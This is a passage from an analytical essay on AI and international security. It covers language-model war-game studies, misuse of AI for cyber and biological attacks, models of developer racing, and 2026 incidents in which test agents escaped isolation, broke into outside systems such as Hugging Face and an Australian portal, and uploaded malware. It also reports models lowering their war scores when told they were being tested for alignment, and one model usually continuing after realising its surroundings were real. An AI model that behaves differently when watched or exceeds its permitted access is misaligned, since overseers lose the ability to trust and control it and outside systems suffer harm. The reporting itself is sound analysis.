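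Rendall and colleagues acknowledge several such benefits. AGI could give governments better information and help them monitor arms control agreements. It might avoid some of the errors that people make when tired, frightened or angry, so delegating decisions to it could make them more rational. It might also help states make binding promises, which would ease the commitment problem.

Better warning could be especially valuable. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a real attack on any day of a crisis. If a system detects 99 per cent of attacks but also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of days without an attack, only half of its alarms will be real. If AI cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, about 91 per cent of alarms would be real.

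However, officials would have more reason to act on an alarm if false alarms were rarer. If false alarms fell tenfold but officials went from acting on one in ten to acting on all of them, the number of mistaken attacks would stay the same. Better warning therefore makes a crisis safer only if leaders still take time to check whether an alarm is real.

### Language models in the leaders' chairs

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and influential experiment on how language models behave in simulated crises. Eight copies of the same model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The experiment tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination.

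All five models escalated at first, even in a neutral scenario that began without a conflict, and the countries they controlled tended to build up their armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 did so in about 0.2 per cent of its actions in the neutral scenario. A version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7 per cent and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now very old, but the experiment showed that training could make a large difference to how a model behaved.

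In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games, each between two nuclear powers. On every turn, each model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. There was a small chance that an accident would make an action more extreme than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell when this had happened.

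At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Three moves reached all-out nuclear war, but only one was deliberate. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, which it described in one case as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident escalated it to all-out war.

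GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference.

The rules probably explain some of the aggression too. On each turn, the side that acted more forcefully generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough won the game. Real governments also have to live with what a war does to their country.

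### Why later results look so different

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study from CSIS and the company Scale AI, found much less nuclear use. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, and varied the wording and which country had the leading role. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. The models chose nuclear threats more often, 8 to 22 per cent of the time depending on the model.

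Part of the contrast comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with about 31 decisions between the two players. Even if each decision independently had only a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap must come from the rules, the scenarios and the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in the benchmark, whereas the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games in Payne's study.

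The models' answers on the benchmark were also often inconsistent. Models gave the same answer on all five attempts for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An adviser that might recommend either a nuclear threat or talks on the same facts is a poor guide in a crisis.

### A direct test of a third player

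In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested whether the number of players matters. In each round, the players chose to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. A player did best by attacking a peaceful opponent, but mutual peace was better than mutual attack. Four models played 20 games under each set of conditions.

| Conditions | Games that ended in war |
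|---|---|
| Two players | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who could send messages | 42.5% |
| Two players who knew the game would last ten rounds | 100% |

Adding a third player made war more common, but each player may have been no more aggressive than before. If two players attack independently and war results 65 per cent of the time, adding a third who is equally likely to attack raises the figure to 79 per cent, close to the actual result. This calculation is rough, because both sides attacked at once in about half of the two-player wars, which suggests that their choices were not independent. The players' stated reasons did shift towards fear of attack when there were three.

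Messages reduced war even though nobody had to keep a promise, which supports the hope that AI could improve crisis communication. But in Payne's games, although Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, it went further than it had announced 60 to 70 per cent of the time in the more dangerous stages. A channel between governments is less useful if one side uses it to build trust for a later deception.

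### What such games can say about real decisions

Small changes in wording can greatly alter the results. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), Chupilkin asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when the question began with a sentence saying that this was a test of alignment with human values, and every model's score dropped. A model that looks peaceful in a safety test may therefore give different advice to a general. Jensen and colleagues report that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

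There is also little evidence about how people would do in the same games. Jensen and colleagues did not give their questions to human experts, but they cite an earlier war game between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

These experiments can reveal weaknesses in particular models, such as inconsistency or recklessness near a deadline, before a government relies on them. They cannot give the probability of a real war, because a president with an AI adviser can ask for more information, call an ally or ignore the advice, and has far more to lose than a model in a game. Payne's games and the benchmark also don't cover crises in which several AI-armed states act at once. Rivera and colleagues included eight countries but never varied the number, so Chupilkin's simple game is the most direct evidence on whether more players make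 war more likely.

### Promises to keep humans in control

By July 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said in some form that humans would keep control of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The exceptions were Israel and North Korea. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the principle together in 2024, and the Trump administration renewed the American commitment in May 2026.

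The promises are loose because the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions or on limits for AI in nuclear operations, and the main ones are not discussing how to enforce the principle. In May 2026, a conference to review the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*). Sethi and Samudra (2026) write that proposals for human control had unusually broad support there at first. According to InDepthNews, only Russia opposed the language on AI in nuclear command in earlier drafts, but the final draft left it out.

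At a UN conference on December 4, the 75 countries that have joined a treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear powers boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

Borea could have kept such a promise throughout the invented crisis, because its AI fired conventional missiles and the earlier mistakes involved a power grid, a port and a radar network. A human would still have made the final decision about nuclear weapons, but would have had only minutes to make it and would have relied on machines for much of the information.

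## What harm could small groups and weak states do with transformative AI?

Threats of retaliation and promises of human control may restrain governments, but they do little to restrain a terrorist group or a weak state that can hide its part in an attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI's gravest effects on security will probably come from such actors. He worries less about war between great powers because he expects nuclear deterrence to survive.

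Fearon expects AGI to speed up two trends already under way. One is wider access to weapons of mass destruction, above all biological and chemical weapons, and perhaps in time radiological or even nuclear ones. The other is what he calls "mass subversion", influence campaigns that destroy the trust a society needs to act together. He is slightly less worried about governments that develop biological or chemical weapons, because they face retaliation and arms control and would have to keep their own people from getting sick.

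Mitre and Predd identified the first trend as one of five problems in 2025, and Mitre (2025) presented all five to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. The others are sudden "wonder weapons", a shift in the balance of power, AI systems that act on their own, and instability between states. According to NSI (2025), a research company that summarised his remarks, Mitre stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse. Wide access, for example, makes it harder for one state to monopolise a wonder weapon but easier for a non-expert to get help with an ordinary weapon.

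### Bostrom's vulnerable world

If AGI let people everywhere design and release deadly, infectious pathogens, Fearon writes, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), makes a general argument of this kind. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the "devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

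- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems and protect global commons, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
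- **Diverse motives.** Many actors care a good deal about their own money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis also covers accidents, first strikes by states and damage that builds up from many small acts, but the version that concerns small groups is called "easy nukes". He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Hundreds of people might then each have destroyed a city.

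A weapon that is hard to make can still threaten civilization if it is destructive enough. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, one group's success would be enough to threaten civilization.

The number of people able to attack matters a great deal, even if almost none of them would. Suppose one person in a million would use such a weapon if they could, and each attempt has a one in ten chance of success.

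| People able to try | Expected attempts | Chance of at least one attempt | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 million | 10 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

One problem with the case for wide access is that giving the general public access does very little for peace between states, while the danger of misuse grows most when millions of people gain access.

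Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. If better protection cut each attempt's chance of success to one in a thousand, the chance of a successful attack in the last row of the table would fall from 63 per cent to 1 per cent.

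### Why the advantage can change sides

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. One common measure is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defence. If it takes $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence, the ratio is three to one. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this ratio can change when both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because the attacker can go around it. Doubling its length closes the gap and makes the wall much more than twice as effective.

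In some models of invasions and software attacks, the attacker gains an advantage at first as both sides spend more, but the defender gains one later. The attacker can initially look for gaps in the defense, but few remain once the defender can cover almost everything.

Suppose, for example, that a software program has 100 hidden flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find the same share, s. If the defender fixes every flaw it finds before the attacker can use it, the attacker can use an average of 100 × s × (1 − s) flaws. The last column shows the result if users install only four in five of the fixes.

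| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if users install every fix | Usable flaws if users install 80% of fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 |
| 99% | 1 | 21 |

Better AI moves both sides down the table. The dangerous period is in the middle, and careless users may never leave it.

However, more investment in defence is not always enough. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a contest in which a defender's initial advantage can shrink as the defender spends more on AI, because an attacker then has more to gain by undermining that AI.

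### Cyberattacks

AI has already changed cyberattacks more than any other kind of misuse. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which attackers used its Claude Code tool both for advice and to carry out attacks on about 30 targets, according to the company's account, reported by Fortune (2025). A year later, Anthropic (2026) described a series of operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals and politically motivated individuals.

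In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to other models. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, roughly eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). AI probably played a part in many of these breaches, but not in all of them. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

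The British agency also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of them. This suggests that AI has so far given attackers more labour rather than new kinds of attack, though more labour can still do a lot of harm. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the best 1 per cent of humans.

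Speed matters because a network usually has several layers of defence, and an intruder has to get through each one before anyone notices. If there are ten layers and an attacker has an even chance of passing each in time, about one attempt in 1,000 will succeed. If faster tools raise the chance at each layer to two in three, about one in 58 will. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that small changes in relative speed can matter as much as enormous changes in the number of attacks. But defenders can slow an intruder down, for instance by locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Attackers also often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms, so they cannot always use the speed AI gives them.

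Defenders can use AI too. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models. Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would exploit the flaws before website owners installed the fixes. Five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

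This was a success for defence, but a well-known flaw in a widely used language gets far more attention than one in a small hospital's old software. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that Garfinkel and Dafoe's later, safer stage arrives only if organisations spend money on defence. It also cites the analyst Andrew Lohn's view that AI will increase both the amount and the complexity of software to protect, even if it helps developers write safer code.

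Open models lag the best closed models by six to seven months in cyber ability, so defenders with access to those closed models have about that long to find and fix flaws before everyone has similar tools. A large bank can probably use this time well, but many local governments cannot, and a poor country may have few people who could do the work.

### Biological weapons

Biology may favour the attacker more than software does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found attackers have the advantage in biosecurity and suggested AI could increase it. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a government has to make, test and distribute a vaccine, and then persuade people to take it.

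Experiments can partly answer whether AI helps untrained people do dangerous biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with some safeguards switched off. The participants spent eight weeks on harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus, with no instructions or human help.

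Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. People with AI did better at growing cells (69 against 55 per cent succeeded), though chance could explain the difference, and they got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A combined analysis put the AI group's success rate on a typical task at about 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI therefore probably helps modestly, and a very large effect is unlikely.

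Results on computer-based tasks look very different. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have held them back. The AI models often did better alone than novices did using them, so people with more practice using the models might gain more.

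*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several smaller trials as well. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

| Trial | Participants | Setting | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory | No significant gain in finished work; modest gains along the way |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
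| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory | Better results, but too few people to be sure |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of a gain |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Several weapon types | No significant gain |

Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing, is the usual explanation for the gap between computer and laboratory results, but it accounts for only part of it. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat records and notebooks from the large trial for one task that began with planning on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing suitable materials. Only 29 of them had gone into the laboratory with a workable plan; the rest had not, often because the AI had given them bad advice. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, or 41 per cent, instead of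 the 21 per cent that the original count implied.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The trial's reassuring result may therefore already be out of date. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is a weak safeguard in any case, because misuse may require only basic laboratory skills.

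Skill is not the only obstacle. Fearon notes that a group that has learned to make a chemical or biological agent still has to produce and deliver it on a large scale, which is difficult and gives the police more chances to notice. An agent that spreads from person to person would remove much of this obstacle, which is why he singles it out as a possible danger from AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold gain from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely, not five times, which gives an idea of how much other barriers matter.

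People with some university biology may warrant closer attention than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that they may gain more from AI because they ask better questions and can spot wrong answers. This fits five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, all of which involved scientists whose work with Claude could have supported biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before their release, called them examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. On this evidence, AI may for now be more useful to a weak state with a few trained biologists than to a lone extremist.

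Anthropic could block these users because it runs Claude on its own computers, but nobody can block the users of a downloaded model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that Beam's developer ran in November 2026 to see whether the model helped novices plan a biological attack more than the open model Kimi K3 did. The trial involved no laboratory work and was too small for a significant result. The comparison is sensible, since Beam adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. But if every developer reasons this way, each open release makes the next one look safer, even while the total risk grows.

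### Drones

AI alone would not let everybody carry out a drone attack, because an attack also needs hardware. But small drones are cheap and widely available, and software that steers them would remove the need for skilled pilots. Yemen's Houthi movement has almost no navy, yet it has used drones and missiles to drive much of the world's merchant shipping away from the Red Sea. In 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack bombers on their airfields. A well-organised group could try a similar attack on a power station.

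Garfinkel and Dafoe think that defence against drone swarms may follow the same pattern as software, though they doubt that missile defence will. A few interceptors leave gaps for a swarm to exploit, but enough interceptors could cover a target completely. Such cover is realistic for an airbase or a parliament, but no country can afford it for every school, market and electricity substation. A terrorist group, unlike an invading army, can pick any target that is unprotected.

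Weak states may benefit more from transformative AI than terrorists do. If AI favours defence in conventional war, as Fearon expects, a small country with thousands of cheap drones could inflict heavy losses on an invader. The same weapons that let a militia close a shipping lane could make a weak government safer from its neighbours.

### Influence campaigns

Individuals, groups and states all have reasons to use AI for propaganda. According to The New York Times, Anthropic found that Russian state media had used Claude to write propaganda disguised as independent journalism. It also found that actors with suspected links to the Chinese and Iranian governments had used Claude to watch dissidents and emigrants.

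Fearon expects AGI to leave people more divided and less sure that anyone can be trusted, as social media has already done to some extent. He considers it fanciful that AGI could quickly make a large majority of people believe whatever its owner wanted. Division and distrust would be enough for many attackers. A foreign government that wants to paralyse a rival, for example, does not have to persuade the rival's citizens of anything in particular.

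This makes it hard to say what would count as a successful defence. AI can help find fake accounts and forged videos, but frequent warnings about forgeries may also lead people to distrust genuine ones. Distrust would also make the other threats harder to handle, because a government that few people believe will struggle to run a vaccination campaign or explain who was behind a blackout.

### How a small group's attack can set states against each other

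Small groups have set off wars between states before. In 1914, young Bosnian Serbs with help from Serbian officers killed the heir to the Austrian throne, and Austria-Hungary held Serbia responsible. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any involvement, and a four-day conflict between the two countries began two weeks later. The killers didn't need advanced weapons in either case, because their attacks led to fighting when one government held another responsible.

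With transformative AI, more groups could do enough damage to provoke such a response, and victims would find it harder to tell who was responsible. A skilled attack used to be a sign that a state was involved, because few others had the people to carry it out. It becomes a weaker sign when a gang can run the same model as an intelligence service.

States can take advantage of the confusion. Mueller lists "expendable proxies" among the means by which a government could attack a rival's AI industry, and notes that a covert attack undermines the threat of punishment. Suppose a weak state would gain 10 from an act of sabotage and lose 50 from retaliation. The threat of retaliation deters the state only if it thinks its chance of being caught and punished is above 20 per cent. If it hires criminals who have attacked many other targets for money, it may reasonably expect the chance to be lower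 than that.

Private companies now make some of the accusations. Anthropic said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind the 2025 espionage campaign. A later Anthropic report linked cases of misuse to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Such disclosures can warn victims much sooner than a government would. But a company mainly sees activity on its own systems, and outsiders usually cannot check its evidence. A mistaken accusation about biological weapons could seriously damage relations between two states.

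A victim may also want to strike the place an attack comes from, whoever is behind it. After al-Qaeda's attacks in September 2001, the United States demanded that Afghanistan's Taliban government hand over the group's leaders, and invaded when it refused. But an AI attack could come from rented servers in a country whose government knows nothing about it. If more hospitals are losing power every hour, the victim will not want to wait for a foreign court to act. It may disable the servers itself, and so attack a country that had no part in the original attack.

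Weak states are especially exposed to this because they are the least able to police their territory. A government without the staff to find a criminal group's servers cannot credibly promise to shut them down. Its neighbours may conclude that they have to do it themselves, repeatedly.

Fearon sees one way constant intrusion could restrain states. A military that suspects enemies have got into its networks cannot be sure that a complicated operation will work, so it may be slower to start one. In a crisis, however, the same suspicion could make it quicker to act. A criminal gang that shut down a radar network for ransom could cause the same alarm as Halden's AI did in Borea.

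## Do more developers mean more accidents and losses of control?

An AI system can break into a hospital's network even if nobody wants it to. Its developer may have trained it badly, tested it carelessly or misjudged what it would do when a task proved too hard. In the worst case, the AI pursues aims of its own and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. Rendall and colleagues count this loss of control among the main dangers of a race, and warn that the AI could gain the dominance its makers wanted for their country.

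### How small risks add up

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds the sea wall along their own shore. The sea comes in wherever the wall is lowest, so one resident's neglect can leave the whole island flooded. AI safety is similar if a single escaped system could do worldwide harm, because one developer's care cannot make up for another's neglect.

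Risks also accumulate over time. If each of n developers has a chance r of causing a disaster in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disaster in T years is:

1 − (1 − r)^(n × T)

If r is 0.1 per cent, the risk over ten years is 1 per cent with one developer, about 10 per cent with ten and 39 per cent with fifty.

Developers will not all be equally careful. If nine developers each have a 0.1 per cent risk of causing a disaster in any given year and one has a 2 per cent risk, the chance of a disaster within ten years is 25 per cent. Halving the careless developer's risk would lower that chance to 17 per cent, while halving the risk of all nine careful developers would lower it only to 22 per cent.

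These figures assume that the number of developers does not affect how much AI the world uses. A single company that ran ten times as many systems might have as many accidents as ten companies. Developers can also learn from each other's smaller failures, which would reduce r over time. But competition could increase r, because a developer that fears losing has a reason to take less care.

### Racing to the precipice

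*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower ability by taking fewer precautions.

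The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' caution doesn't affect the risk, because the model ends when the first AI is built. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much teams mind losing. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

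Suppose that nobody knows any team's ability, including their own, and that all teams choose the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. However, the team already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and its AI would now be less safe in that case. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

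s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The paper derives similar formulas for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of all three formulas with μ set to 2.

| Chance of disaster | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
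| Each team knows its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone knows everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every row, and teams that mind losing less are safer. Surprisingly, knowledge increases the risk, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's ability is public, the leading team sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by e, so it takes very few precautions in a close race. This counts against Kreps's hope that a more transparent race would be safer, although in some cases with low μ and low e, the model finds full openness safer than private knowledge.

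Extra teams can reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own ability, e is 0.5 and μ is 6, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Wide access to transformative AI might increase the number of teams (n) but reduce how much each one minds losing the race (e), since a company or country that loses will soon have the technology anyway. When nobody knows any team's ability, the risk depends on e multiplied by n, so ten teams with an e of 0.2 are exactly as careful as two teams with an e of 1. But in a world of many holders, the teams that come second and third also finish their AI, and each adds a risk that the model doesn't include.

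### Later models of racing developers

Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, studied a population of teams that copy whichever approach earns more. A reckless team works v times as fast as a careful one but has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its gains. If the prize is close, recklessness spreads even though all the teams would be better off careful whenever:

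1 − 1/v < p < 1 − 1/(3v)

For a reckless team that works twice as fast, this range runs from 50 to 83 per cent. Careful teams do better above it because recklessness is so dangerous. Below it, the teams as a group gain from taking risks, so the paper warns against regulating every race alike. That conclusion depends on the disaster hurting only the team that causes it. If it hurt other people too, society would want caution at much lower levels of risk.

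In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager (2023) model developers who divide their spending between safety and performance. They found that a large enough subsidy to a single developer could make the chance of disaster as low as one liked, because a developer far ahead of its rivals can be careful without losing its lead. Taken alone, this result favours concentration. But the model does not include war, and a government that gave one company such a lead would also give rival states more to fear.

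### AI agents in other people's computers

In 2026, AI agents from four large American developers entered real outside systems without permission. The best documented case began in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, where agents meant to work in isolation found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages. In July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained some private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and attributes it partly to the agents' tendency to cheat on tasks and to keep trying when a task seemed impossible.

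People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In May, a team noticed agents exchanging messages and going online, and on June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop.

Another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website on June 19. Its task was to research medical spending, and it retrieved non-public data from a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents that the government released to parliament:

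| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff see the email |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office has heard, nine days after the email |

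Australia's prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, bringing its published total to 19. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the company rated two of the four "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them.

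Anthropic disclosed four incidents from its own cybersecurity tests. The Claude models were told they had no internet access, but an error had left them connected. One model uploaded malware to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Another attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. A third stopped when it realised that its surroundings were real, but it usually continued when researchers reran parts of the test.

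Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. It later judged that the models had behaved recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It found no sign that the models had worked together or hidden what they did. In a separate case reported in August by the British government's AI Security Institute, Claude took unauthorised actions online after testers deliberately gave it internet access (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)).

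Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

Many of these agents ran without the safeguards that the companies put on public products, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often ordinary use leads to a break-in. They also can't show which company is the most careful, because a company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does not search. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 test records, found only three of its four incidents. After finding the fourth, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. A smaller developer might never have noticed any of the four,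 and OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match its agents' abilities soon.

Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that such accidents may become a permanent feature of economies that use AI. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct errors. Jackson argues that countries have a reason to be careful even while they compete, because one that adopts AI later but has fewer accidents could gain more in the long run than the first adopter. This incentive is weaker when the damage falls on someone else, as it did on Hugging Face and the Australian government.

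### If the agent had come from an enemy

Australia and the United States are allies, and the Australian government had no reason to think Washington had ordered the breach. In the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, Cory Alpert, a former White House official, asks what would have happened if the agent had belonged to a Russian or Chinese organisation. Australia would naturally have assumed that a rival government had chosen to attack it.

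Suppose an Indian company's test agent entered a Pakistani government network during a border crisis. The company might not find out for weeks, as happened with OpenAI. India's government would then deny the intrusion in good faith, and Pakistan would have no more reason to believe it than Borea had to believe Corin. If the company did find out, it might hesitate to admit to an attack on a hostile state, and an email to a public tip-off address would be unlikely to resolve the dispute.

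Real accidents also make good cover for deliberate attacks. Hackers linked to China have used AI agents against Taiwan, with a toolkit built from freely available software (Security Affairs, *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*). The more often agents cause accidents, the more believable it becomes for an attacker to say "it was an accident", and the less a victim can learn from that claim. The law offers little help because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in (Sokhansanj 2026, *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*).

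States have hacked each other for decades without much escalation. An article on AI agents in the online journal Just Security attributes this partly to the human operators who kept each operation within limits. An AI agent that will not give up on its task may go further than any government would have chosen. This matters most when the target is a military network, like the one that carried Borea's radar data.

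An AI error can be dangerous even if no agent breaks into anything. In September 2026, according to Alpert, American forces were preparing to intercept a ship in the Middle East because of an AI-generated assessment that China was using it to move parts of a nuclear weapon. Officials checked the intelligence in time and found that a chatbot had made it up.

### Could AI systems keep one another in check?

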